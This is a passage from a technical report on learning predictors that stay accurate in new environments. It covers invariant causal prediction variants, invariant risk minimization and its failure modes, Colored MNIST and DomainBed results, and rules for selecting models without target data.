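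But the theorem concerns the worst case, and real hospital data isn't constructed to encode logic puzzles. A fast method may still work on most datasets in practice, and researchers can sometimes prove that it will under assumptions that exclude the hard cases.

### Faster methods with stronger assumptions

Gu and colleagues propose one such method. For each feature, they search the subsets of at most k features that include it for the one whose regression predictions vary least between environments. That subset's variation sets the penalty on the feature's coefficient in a regression on the pooled data. In the hospital example with k = 1, regressing on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both hospitals, so X₁ gets no penalty. Regressing on X₂ alone gives 0.95 in one hospital and 0.91 in the other, so X₂ gets a penalty. If the environments are varied enough and every direct cause belongs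 to some invariant subset of at most k features, a large enough penalty weight yields the causal predictor.

In one test, the method predicted the daily returns of two property companies' shares from the returns of other large American companies. In the worst of four later periods, it explained 13% of the variance for the first share and 5% for the second. The best competing method explained 5% for the first share, and every competing method did worse on the second than always predicting zero. These gains are small and come from only two shares, but they are gains in prediction under new conditions.

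Wang and colleagues avoid subsets altogether by looking for a predictor with the same risk in every environment. With m environments, they minimize

largest risk + γm × (largest risk − average risk),

where the penalty weight γ sets how strongly to punish unequal risks. They assume that the environments differ only through random disturbances added to the features, and that nothing disturbs Y. They also require that some weighted average of the environments has stronger disturbances than another, in every direction in the space of features. Two environments can be enough, however many features there are.

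The hospital example satisfies these conditions. The variance of exposure is higher by 3 in hospital B than in hospital A, and the variance of the instrument noise by 0.4. By the earlier error formula for a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the risk in B minus the risk in A is therefore

3(1 − a − b)² + 0.4b².

Both terms are at least zero, so the risks are equal only if b = 0 and a = 1. These values give the causal predictor. In the report's first example, requiring equal risks selected the spurious feature, but the noise in Y differed between environments there, and this method assumes that it does not.

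The objective is nonconvex, so in general gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the coefficients in the direction that lowers the objective fastest) could settle at a poor solution. The main result of Wang and colleagues is that, under their assumptions, every point where the method could settle is close to the causal coefficients, and closer as γ grows. Unlike the standard version of ICP, the method also allows hidden common causes of the features and the outcome.

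The method's drawback is its requirement about disturbances. Suppose the two hospitals' noise levels were swapped, so that hospital B had more varied exposures but the better instrument. The difference in risk would then be 3(1 − a − b)² − 0.4b², which is zero for infinitely many predictors. Of these, the one with the lowest risk puts a weight of about 0.61 on the symptom reading, so the method would choose a spurious predictor even with unlimited data. ICP would still find X₁, because the other three subsets still fail.

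### Probabilities instead of a verdict

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, replace the accept-or-reject decision with a probability for each subset. They fit one model of the outcome to the pooled data and a separate model to each environment. A subset's probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied, for every data point, by the ratio

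(probability of the outcome under the pooled model) / (probability of the outcome under that environment's own model).

If a subset is invariant, the two models agree and the ratios stay close to 1. Otherwise, the pooled model is a compromise that fits worse, so the product of the ratios shrinks as data accumulate. With 100 patients from each hospital and equal prior probabilities, the empty subset is typically about ten thousand times less probable than X₁.

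Wu and colleagues prove that if exactly one subset is invariant, its probability tends to 1 as the data and the number of environments grow, and does so faster when the environments differ more. If several subsets are invariant, the probability spreads over them. With the two nearly identical exposure measurements, the analyst would see two good candidates, whereas ICP returns nothing. If no subset is exactly invariant, the probability concentrates on the one that comes closest. This is useful when the assumptions hold only roughly, but it means the method selects a subset even when ICP would have rejected them all, and it has no equivalent of ICP's 1 − α limit on false claims.

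Calculating these probabilities exactly still requires going through every subset. For larger problems, Wu and colleagues approximate them by giving each feature an independent inclusion probability, which they adjust by gradient steps. The consistency proof does not cover this approximation. In simulations with 450 features, it recovered exactly the right set almost every time once there were about 40 environments, while methods that first screened the features down to ten almost never did. With only two environments, it usually returned no features.

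They also tested their approximation on an updated version of the yeast data, with 262 ordinary samples. It used all 6,169 other genes as features and made 371 correct predictions, while ICP, restricted to ten screened candidates, made 67. It also had the highest proportion of correct predictions among the methods compared. Its advantage over ICP comes partly from avoiding the screening step, so the comparison doesn't show that the probabilities themselves are better than the tests.

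All these methods choose among features that somebody has already measured and named. When the input is a photograph, no subset of the pixels is likely to have a stable relationship to the outcome, so a network has to learn suitable features as well as select them.

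## Can a neural network be trained to be invariant?

Subset tests fail on photographs because the same pixel may show fur in one picture and sky in the next. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the real-world things a camera captures, not between pixels. Text has the same problem, because the tenth word of one review may have little to do with the tenth word of another.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) lets a network compute its own features and looks for invariance among them. Suppose we want to tell cows from camels, and most photographs of cows show green pasture. The background is green in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. A network trained on the pooled pictures can do well by treating green as a sign of a cow. But the link between green and cows is stronger in one country than in the other, so the best rule based on the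 background differs between them. The best rule based on the animal's shape can be the same in both.

### One classifier for every environment

IRM divides the network into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a final classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. The objective has two levels:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

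Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e. The first line is the ERM objective, which keeps the model accurate. The constraint rules out any representation for which different environments need different final classifiers. With squared error or the usual classification loss, the constraint amounts to the weaker form of invariance described earlier, which requires only the average outcome given the features to be the same in every environment.

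Solving this exactly is expensive, because each change to Φ requires finding the best classifier for every environment again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty. They first considered the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, but this distance behaves badly. As the representation gives a spurious feature less and less weight, the best classifier compensates by giving it more, so the distance does not shrink towards zero as the representation approaches the invariant one. A gradient avoids this problem. They also fix w at the number 1, since the representation can absorb any other scale, and f then stands for the whole predictor:

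minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (d/dw Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ] over f.

The derivative measures how quickly the risk in environment e would change if we multiplied all the model's outputs by a number slightly above 1. If the derivative is zero in every environment and the loss is convex, rescaling the outputs would not improve the model in any of them. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

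In the two-hospital example, exposure X₁ causes illness Y, which determines a symptom reading X₂. The pooled model has a derivative of −0.24 in hospital A and +0.24 in hospital B. Multiplying its outputs by 1.07 would minimize the error in A, and multiplying them by 0.98 would minimize it in B. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so rescaling the outputs would not reduce the error that ERM minimizes, but their squares add up to a penalty of 0.11. The model that uses X₁ alone has a derivative of zero in both hospitals.

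### Equal errors instead of equal classifiers

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and others proposed in 2021, penalizes differences in the risks themselves. Yoshida and Slavakis explain the reasoning behind it. A model's risk on a mixture of two environments is the same mixture of its two risks. If we allow negative weights, such as 1.5 for hospital B and −0.5 for hospital A, we get the risk in an imaginary environment that differs from A in the same way as B, but 1.5 times as much. The pooled model, whose error is 0.112 in A and 0.349 in B, would have an error of 0.47 there.

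Training then minimizes the largest risk over all such combinations, with a limit on how negative the weights may be. This is equivalent to the objective Wang and colleagues used for linear models, which is the largest risk plus a multiple of its distance from the average. Krueger and others also found that a simpler version was stable and effective. It adds the variance of the risks across environments to the ERM objective as a penalty.

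IRM allows the errors to differ as long as the same classifier is best in every environment, which matters when the outcome is noisier in some environments than in others. In the earlier example of C, Y and S, the noise in Y varied, so requiring equal errors favoured the spurious feature S. IRM correctly selects C with the same two noise levels, because the only linear predictors with a zero derivative in both environments are C and the constant zero, and C has the lower error.

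### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, an artificial task that became the standard demonstration. They started with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even a perfect reading of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

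Colour is therefore the better predictor in training, and a model that used nothing else would score 85% there and 10% in the test. The 2019 results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

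IRM recovered most of the accuracy that ERM lost, although no one had specified that colour was the problem. But the comparison favoured IRM, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its hyperparameters partly by its accuracy in the test environment, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*

Later experiments with the same colours give conflicting results for IRM. Yoshida and Slavakis, using a larger network, report 64.7% for IRM and 30.9% for ERM with the colours reversed. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, report 15.2% for IRM and 28.3% for ERM. The two IRM results differ by about 50 points on a toy problem, so the method depends heavily on how people set it up.

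### Too few environments

Unlike ICP, IRM can mix the recorded features into new ones, and a mixture may look invariant by coincidence. The two hospitals already allow this. Suppose all the variables are normally distributed, and consider the predictor

f = −(6/29)X₁ + (30/29)X₂.

In both hospitals, the average severity of patients with a given value of f is exactly f, so the predictor satisfies IRM's original constraint and also has zero penalty. IRM selects it over X₁ alone because its average error is 0.40, compared with 1 for X₁. But it relies on the symptom reading even more than the pooled model does, and in a hospital with instrument noise of t = 9 its error would be about 9.7, compared with 5.4 for the pooled model. Risk extrapolation would rule it out because its error differs between hospitals, at 0.14 in A and 0.66 in B. IRM would also rule it out if a third hospital were added,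 unless the three hospitals' variances of exposure and instrument noise, plotted against each other, fell on a straight line.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs in a linear classification model. In their model, the invariant features have the same joint distribution with the label in every environment, while the mean of the spurious features for each label depends on the environment. They proved that, except in degenerate cases, IRM finds the invariant predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. With no more environments than spurious dimensions, the best solution to the IRM objective uses spurious features.

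A weighted sum of d spurious features has d adjustable weights, and requiring the same final classifier to be best in every environment imposes one linear equation per environment. These equations generally have a solution if there are no more environments than spurious features. IRM then selects the resulting combination over the invariant features alone, because its extra information about the label lowers the training risk. Backgrounds, lighting, cameras and image processing can easily give a photograph more spurious dimensions than a dataset has environments. The hospitals need a third environment despite having only one spurious feature because the variance of exposure differs between them, whereas this model assumes it is the same.

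For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training data and all the features on inputs far from it. Almost no training examples fall in the far region, so the penalty is tiny, and with many spurious dimensions, detecting the difference would take an exponentially large sample. In a new environment far from the training ones, nearly every input falls in the far region, and the classifier behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, it misclassifies nearly every input.

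This proves that a bad solution can score almost perfectly on IRM's objective, but not that training a network will find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their own results to penalties on the variance of the risks, so switching to risk extrapolation doesn't remove the problem.

### What the gradient misses

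The practical penalty has its own weakness, which adding environments may not fix. IRM's original constraint compares w with every possible classifier on top of the representation, whereas the derivative only tests whether multiplying all the outputs by one number would lower the loss.

Kamath and colleagues show the difference in a simplified Colored MNIST with two inputs, the digit group and the colour. The label is −1 or +1. The digit group doesn't match the label 10% of the time, and the colour doesn't match it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. They required the derivative to be exactly zero in both environments and solved for the model with the lowest training loss.

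When digit and colour both point to +1, this model outputs 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, it outputs 0.294, but the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The output is therefore too high in the first case and too low in the second. Scaling the outputs up would reduce the second error but increase the first. These effects cancel exactly in both environments, so the derivative is zero even though the model still uses colour.

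When the colour disagreed with the label 90% of the time, IRM's loss (half the squared error) was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the truly invariant model. Adding any number of environments in which the colour disagrees less than 28% of the time would not change IRM's solution. Real networks trained with IRM on images with these rates did about as well as those trained with ERM, rather than worse. IRM still had a clear advantage on the original Colored MNIST rates.

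Large networks can also make the penalty uninformative simply by fitting the training data closely. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where δ is the total training risk and L limits how fast the derivative can change with the scale. Any model with a low enough training risk therefore has a small penalty, whichever features it uses. They propose two modified versions of IRM that apply the idea of risk extrapolation to the penalty. On Colored MNIST, IRM's penalty was close to zero during the last 50 passes through the training data, while its accuracy in the test environment stayed below that of the modified versions. The better of the two versions raised average accuracy over four image datasets from 68.2% to 69.3%.

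### Small samples

The calculations so far assume that we know each environment's distribution exactly. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time, while the colour disagrees with it 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. Requiring a derivative of exactly zero gives the invariant model. When they changed each rate by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, the same requirement gave a model that always outputs zero. With real data, the penalty weight therefore has to stay finite and should increase only as the sample grows. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the weight.

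Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, offers a guarantee for a different method, ERM with a penalty on the size of the learned function. With E training environments, N examples in each and a loss no greater than M, the bound says that with probability 1 − δ

target risk − training error ≤ β·√(ln(1/δ)/(2EN)) + 2√2·M·d,

where β limits how much the training error changes when another environment replaces one of those in the training data, and d is the average distance between the training and target distributions. A stronger penalty on size lowers the bound on β. But the first term is too small as stated, because the proof multiplies the deviation by the number of examples without doing the same to β.

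Even if the first term were correct, the second would limit the guarantee. It does not shrink with more data, and nobody can calculate it without data from the target environment. The distance d can be at most 0.83, and once d is above 0.35, the second term alone exceeds the maximum possible loss. Zheng's guarantee is therefore of little use for the large shifts that motivate IRM.

### More varied training data

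Zheng and Teng ask whether suitable training environments could make special methods unnecessary. They trained a network with ERM on Colored MNIST, with the colour disagreeing with the label 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. When they raised the 20% to 50%, accuracy with the colours reversed rose from 28.3% to 49.5%. IRM improved more, from 15.2% to 57.4%. A network given only greyscale images reached about 64.5%.

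ERM still used colour after training on the more varied environments, but less than after training on the more similar ones. When Zheng and Teng swapped red and green in test images from the 10% environment, its accuracy fell by 33 points rather than 55.

They conclude that large differences between training environments bring ERM closer to the invariant predictor. But their experiment also changed how well colour predicted the label on average. In the pooled training data, colour agreed with the label 85% of the time at first and 70% afterwards, below the digit's 75%. That drop is a reason to expect ERM to rely less on colour, even if the differences between environments had no effect.

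Their linear analysis has the same ambiguity. As in the hospital example, pooled regression gives little weight to an effect of the outcome when that effect is very noisy on average. Even for two identical hospitals with instrument noise of t = 20, it would give the symptom reading a weight below 0.05. The useful environments for ERM are therefore those in which the spurious correlation is weak or reversed. IRM, like ICP, needs the environments to differ.

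### How strong the penalty should be

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as the pressure towards invariance increases. They used PACS, a set of images in four styles (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), and held one style out as the target. Unlike IRM's penalty, theirs makes the features of each class, such as dogs, have the same distribution in every training style. They also trained a separate classifier to guess an image's style from its features.

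| Penalty weight | Accuracy in guessing the style | Accuracy in the target environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

At the highest weight, the features reveal almost nothing about the style, since guessing among the three training styles would be right a third of the time. They also reveal almost nothing about the class, since 16.1% is close to chance for the seven classes in PACS. Only one of the five non-zero weights did better than no penalty, by 2.5 points on a single split of one dataset. Identifying that weight required measuring accuracy in the target environment, which a developer usually cannot do when choosing the weight.

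Nguyen and colleagues argue that requiring invariance across every environment discards features that are stable in only some of them. In a test with rotated and coloured digits, they divided a fixed number of training images among more and more environments. With a strong penalty on differences in feature statistics, accuracy peaked at 67.7% with 11 environments and fell to 59.8% with 17. With a penalty weight 500 times smaller, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell only to 69.4%.

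This is hard to reconcile with IRM's theory, in which extra environments can only help. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, some features are perfectly invariant, so the penalty doesn't remove them however many environments we add. If real features are only roughly invariant, each new environment makes a strong penalty more likely to remove them.

Nguyen and colleagues instead divide the final part of the network into several "experts" and align the features only between the environments that each expert mainly handles. On PACS, this architecture averaged 89.1% with no alignment, 87.1% with alignment across all the training environments and 90.9% with selective alignment. The selective version needed two further training terms, which control how the network divides images among the experts. Without them it scored 89.0%, no better than with no alignment.

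## How should one choose among trained models without data from the target?

Every training method described so far has settings that the developer has to choose. Nguyen and colleagues could identify the one useful penalty weight only because they measured accuracy in the target environment. A developer without data from the target has to pick one of the many models that a search over settings produces. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice always rests on an assumption about how the target relates to the training environments. They therefore regard a training method without a selection rule as incomplete.

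### Rules that use only accuracy

Pooled validation is a form of fit-based selection that holds out part of the data from every training environment, combines these parts, and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the target resembles the training environments, and it requires almost no computation beyond training. If a spurious feature improves average accuracy across the training environments, it favours models that use that feature.

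Leave-one-environment-out validation simulates the move to a new environment. For each combination of settings, the developer trains one model per training environment, leaving that environment out, and measures the model's accuracy there. The developer then takes the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all the data. This assumes that the training environments and the target come from the same wider population of environments. With 20 combinations of settings and four environments, it takes 81 training runs instead of 20. Each validation run also trains on one fewer environment. If there are only two, each of these runs trains on a single environment, but IRM needs at least two to compare.

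Worst-group validation selects the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group or training environment. A model's error on any mix of the groups can't exceed its error on the worst one, so the rule suits a developer who expects the mix to change but each group to stay the same. In the report's earlier example, a model had an error of 5% on nine tenths of the data and 30% on the rest. Suppose a second model has errors of 10% and 15% on the same two groups. Pooled validation selects the first model, which has an overall error of 7.5% against 10.5%, while worst-group validation selects the second. If the proportions reverse in the target, the first model's error rises to 27.5% and the second's only to 14.5%.

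Worst-group validation requires someone to label the groups, and the smallest group can determine the result. With 200 validation examples from a group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of almost 9 percentage points at 95% confidence, even for a single model fixed in advance.

Target validation chooses the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the target environment. Researchers call this an oracle, because a developer usually has no such data when choosing. In research, it can show that a search produced a good model that the other rules did not select. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow only one evaluation for each combination of settings, on the final checkpoint. Without some limit, a researcher could train on the target data.

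### DomainBed

To find out how much these rules matter, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing training methods under identical conditions. The first version, from 2020, covered nine algorithms, including ERM and IRM, and seven image datasets. Each environment served as the target in turn. For every algorithm and target, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, applied pooled, leave-one-out and target validation to the resulting models, and repeated the whole study three times. In total, they trained 45,900 neural networks. The 2021 version covered fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks.

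Colored MNIST gave the clearest result. These are the average accuracies over its three targets:

| Selection rule | IRM, 2020 | ERM, 2020 | IRM, 2021 | ERM, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 51.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 36.3% | 34.2% | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Target validation | 70.2% | 58.5% | 67.7% | 57.8% |

IRM scores about ten points higher than ERM with target validation, but the two score the same with pooled validation, which a developer could use in practice. A paper that reported only one row of this table could therefore show either a large improvement from IRM or none.

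The detailed results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in the published version show where the difference comes from. The three environments differ in how often an image's colour agrees with its label:

| Agreement in the target | Pooled: ERM / IRM | Leave-one-out: ERM / IRM | Target validation: ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.7 / 72.5 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 71.8 / 72.0 |
| 80% | 72.9 / 73.3 | 50.1 / 51.2 | 72.9 / 72.5 |
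| 10% | 10.0 / 10.2 | 10.0 / 23.1 | 28.7 / 58.5 |

IRM's whole advantage comes from the last row. When that environment is the target, a model that follows colour scores 85% on the pooled validation data, while a model that ignores colour can score at most 75%. Selecting by pooled validation accuracy therefore favours a model that follows colour over an invariant one whenever the search contains both. The IRM search drew penalty weights between 0.1 and 100,000, so some of the 20 candidates probably had almost no penalty and behaved like ERM.

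Worst-group validation would also choose the model that follows colour, since that model scores 80% in its worse environment and a model that reads the digit scores only 75%. Leave-one-out validation would choose it too, because a model that learns to follow colour in either training environment does well in the other.

Leave-one-out also failed on the two easy targets, for a different reason. When the target is the 90% environment, the rule trains on the 80% environment and tests on the 10% one, then does the reverse. A network that learns to follow colour in one is right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% in both, so it ranks higher. This probably explains why the ERM models chosen this way performed exactly at chance. Pooled validation worked well for the same target because colour is nearly useless when the two training environments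 are combined.

### Beyond Colored MNIST

Across all seven datasets, changing ERM's selection rule affected average accuracy more than replacing ERM with the best algorithm did. In the published version, ERM averaged 66.6% with pooled validation, 63.2% with leave-one-out and 68.7% with target validation. The best algorithm with pooled validation was CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features between environments, and it beat ERM by only 0.9 points.

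Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. They also conclude that no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule, but in their own table CORAL averaged 65.0% with leave-one-out, 1.8 points more than ERM.

Leave-one-out did worse than pooled validation even without Colored MNIST, with ERM averaging 67.6% against 69.1% on the other six datasets. One possible reason is that leave-one-out compares settings using models trained on one environment fewer than the final model. On datasets with four environments, including the target, the compared models are trained on two environments and the final model on three. A longer search didn't help either. With 100 combinations of settings instead of 20 on PACS, the dataset of four image styles, ERM scored 85.2% with pooled validation, 84.4% with leave-one-out and 88.0% with target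 validation, so the candidates included better models than those selected by either practical rule.

DomainBed did not try selecting by invariance, so these results don't show that invariance is useless for selection. It also contains few cases where we would expect invariance to help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment clearly changes the relationship between image and label. In the others, the environment mostly changes the images. *OoD-Bench* (2022) turns this distinction into two measures, "diversity shift" for new kinds of input and "correlation shift" for changed links between features and labels. It says the distinction may explain why specialised algorithms look no better than ERM.

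Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined another weakness of the benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. Except on the MNIST datasets, DomainBed starts from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of household objects in four styles, training only the last layer of such a network gave slightly higher accuracy in the target environments than training all of it (67.9% against 65.5%). When they started from a network trained on images without labels, training every layer was better (57.3% against 43.4%). Some of the accuracy attributed to a training method in DomainBed therefore comes from the earlier training on ImageNet.

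Yu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy researchers can gain by consulting target data. On two large image datasets, validating on target data raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points over ordinary validation. This advantage shrank by 35% to 79% when a single choice of settings had to serve three target environments. A published gain of half a point on one target could therefore come from a little tuning on target data. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on several targets.

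### Calibration across environments

None of the rules so far measures invariance. A developer can do so with the same validation data by checking whether a model's predictions mean the same thing in every environment. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, extend this to several environments. For every environment e and every probability p that the model f gives, they require

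E[Y | f(X) = p, environment e] = p.

Suppose a classifier gives each patient in a group a 90% probability of being ill. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something that differs between the hospitals.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and averages the gap within each bin:

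ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |mean outcome in bin b − mean prediction in bin b|,

where n_b of the n examples fall into bin b. On Colored MNIST, a model that follows colour would be 85% confident in every answer after training on the pooled data. Its answers are right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so its ECE is 0.05 in each. A model that reads only the digit is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both, so its ECE is zero.

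A model that gives 50% for every image also has an ECE of zero, so the rule needs a minimum accuracy. Wald and colleagues first recalibrate each candidate by fitting a non-decreasing curve from its outputs to the observed outcomes. Without this step, a model that was merely overconfident everywhere would look unstable. They then discard candidates whose pooled validation accuracy is below a threshold and choose the remaining candidate with the lowest average ECE.

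They tested the rule on 300 Colored MNIST models, 100 each trained with ERM, IRM and a penalty on miscalibration. Choosing by validation accuracy alone gave a model with 85.4% accuracy in training and 11.0% in the target. With a threshold below 75%, the calibration rule gave a model with 65.0% accuracy in the target. Across all the models, target accuracy had a correlation of −0.92 with average ECE and −0.59 with IRM's penalty.

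This is a large improvement, and it requires only data that every developer with two environments already has. But target accuracy fell sharply once the threshold rose above 75%, the accuracy of the best invariant model. Wald and colleagues knew that figure from how Colored MNIST was made, although nobody would know it in a hospital.

The rule also has some theoretical support. Wald and colleagues study a linear model in which the outcome causes normally distributed features, d of them spurious. They prove that a classifier calibrated in more than 2d environments gives the spurious features no weight, except in degenerate cases. With fewer environments, a model that uses spurious features can still be right on average for every value it predicts. In the two-hospital example, this was true of −(6/29)X₁ + (30/29)X₂, which relies mainly on the symptom reading. For continuous outcomes, Wald and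 colleagues also require the predicted variance to be correct, which rules out this predictor because its error differs between the hospitals.

Most of their evidence from real data is about improving calibration, not using it to select models. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, training the top layers for calibration in four of them raised ERM's accuracy in the fifth from 66.7% to 75.8%. Recalibrating the finished model instead gave 71.2%, whether the method limited the worst error in any training hospital or pooled the data and ignored the differences between hospitals. On satellite images, recalibration that considered each environment did better than pooled recalibration in the worst region, at 37.2% against 33.1%.

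### Variation of the features

Instead of examining a model's final predictions, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examine the features inside it. They define the variation of a feature φ as

V(φ) is the largest distance between the distributions P(φ | y, e) and P(φ | y, e′) over all classes y and all pairs of environments e and e′.

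The selection score is then

validation accuracy − r × variation of the model's features,

with a weight r that the developer sets. In their experiments on benchmark datasets, this score chose models with higher target accuracy than validation accuracy alone did.

For Colored MNIST, we can measure a feature's variation as the largest difference between environments in the probability of any event, given the label. Among images with a given label, the colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other, so its variation is 0.1. The digit group matches the label in 75% of cases in both environments, so its variation is zero. A large enough r therefore favours the digit.

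Such a score relies on an assumption about how much a feature's variation can grow outside the training environments. Ye and colleagues call a problem learnable if some function s limits this growth. An informative feature with variation V in training must have variation of at most s(V) over all environments, and s(V) must approach zero as V does. In Colored MNIST, the variation of colour is 0.1 across the training environments and 0.8 when the target is included, so s(0.1) must be at least 0.8. If colour had agreed with the label equally often in both training environments, its variation there would have been zero and no such function would exist. We can't determine from training data whether a problem is learnable in this sense.

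*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that most algorithms fail on Colored MNIST because they become invariant only on the training environments. Such models would score highly if the score were calculated on those environments.

Ye and colleagues prove a limit on how much a model's worst error can increase outside training. In its most general form, the limit is a constant times s(V) raised to the power α²/(α + d)², where d is the number of features and α describes how regular their distributions are. When there are many features, reducing s(V) barely lowers the limit. For example, with α = 1 and d = 9, the power is 1/100, so reducing s(V) from 1 to 0.01 lowers the limit by less than 5%.

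The definition also suits only some causal structures, because it is based on whether the features look the same for a given outcome. Wang and Veitch showed that this is the right property when the outcome causes the features. But in the two-hospital example, the exposure causes the illness, and patients with the same severity have different typical exposures in the two hospitals. For very severe cases, the variation of exposure approaches its maximum of 1, while that of the symptom reading is only 0.37. The score would therefore rate the exposure as less stable than the symptom reading, even though the exposure is the cause.

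### Stability under altered inputs

A developer with only one training environment can still alter the inputs and check whether the predictions change. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, propose a score they call effective invariance. For one image and an altered copy of it,

EI = √(p · p′) if the model predicts the same class for both, and 0 otherwise,

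where p and p′ are the model's confidence in its two predictions. A model that gives the same class with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The model's overall score is the average over all images. The calculation requires no labels.

They calculated the score for 150 ImageNet models, using rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, on the standard test images and on shifted sets such as sketches and artworks. The correlation between the score and accuracy was above 0.915 on the test sets in their main comparison, and above 0.84 when they removed the images' colour instead of rotating them. Including confidence in the score made a difference. A common alternative, which measures the distance between the two full sets of class probabilities, tracked accuracy well on the standard images but had almost no consistent relationship with it on three shifted sets.

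These correlations are impressive, but Deng and colleagues calculated the score on images from each test set, so the method requires unlabelled inputs from the target. Their models also ranged from small, old networks to very large ones trained on far more data, and bigger training sets improved both accuracy and invariance. The correlations therefore don't show that the score can pick the best of 20 runs of one architecture. Deng and colleagues also expect the relationship between the score and accuracy to differ for networks designed to be invariant to rotation.

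The choice of alteration matters even more. A Colored MNIST model that predicts from colour alone gives the same answer however we rotate the digit, so it would score very well on invariance to rotation. Removing the colour would reveal this reliance, but a developer who chooses that test must already know that colour is irrelevant, and could train on greyscale images instead.

### Agreement with a known causal graph

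Sometimes earlier research has established part of the causal graph. Kyono and van der Schaar (2019), in *Improving Model Robustness Using Causal Knowledge*, use such a graph to rank trained networks. They replace the outcome with a model's predictions and calculate the joint likelihood of the predictions and input variables under the graph. They report that this identified models more robust to new conditions, on both public and synthetic data.

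The two-hospital example shows how a graph can provide evidence against a model. Exposure affects the symptom reading only through the illness, so the two are unrelated among equally ill patients. The pooled model's prediction is a weighted sum of exposure and the reading, with positive weights, so among patients with the same prediction, those with higher exposure always have lower readings. The predictions therefore lack a property that the graph implies for the illness. This check can't distinguish the causal model from one that uses only the symptom reading, since both pass. Predictions also lack the random noise of the real outcome, so even a perfect causal predictor doesn't match the graph exactly. A developer who trusts the graph enough to use this check could also use it to choose the features before training.

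### How much should stability count?

Except for the one based on a graph, each of these scores leaves the developer with a number to set, whether a weight or a minimum accuracy. A small example shows what depends on it. Three models have the following accuracies in two training environments:

| Model | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 90% | 10 |
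| B | 80% | 79% | 79.5% | 1 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Suppose we select the model with the highest score, where the score is the mean accuracy minus w times the gap. Model A scores 90 − 10w, B scores 79.5 − w, and C scores 50. A therefore scores highest when w is below 10.5/9 (about 1.17), B when w is between 1.17 and 29.5, and C, which may be guessing, when w is above 29.5.

With two environments, the mean minus half the gap is the lower of the two accuracies, so worst-group validation is the same as setting w to 0.5, and it selects A. Choosing a larger w amounts to predicting that accuracy will be lower on the target than in either training environment. Suppose the environments are two successive years and each model keeps losing accuracy at the same rate. Two thirds of a year after the second, A and B would both be at 78.3%, which is the tie at w = 1.17, and from then on B would be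 better. A is therefore the better choice if the model will be replaced within six months, and B if it will be kept for three years.

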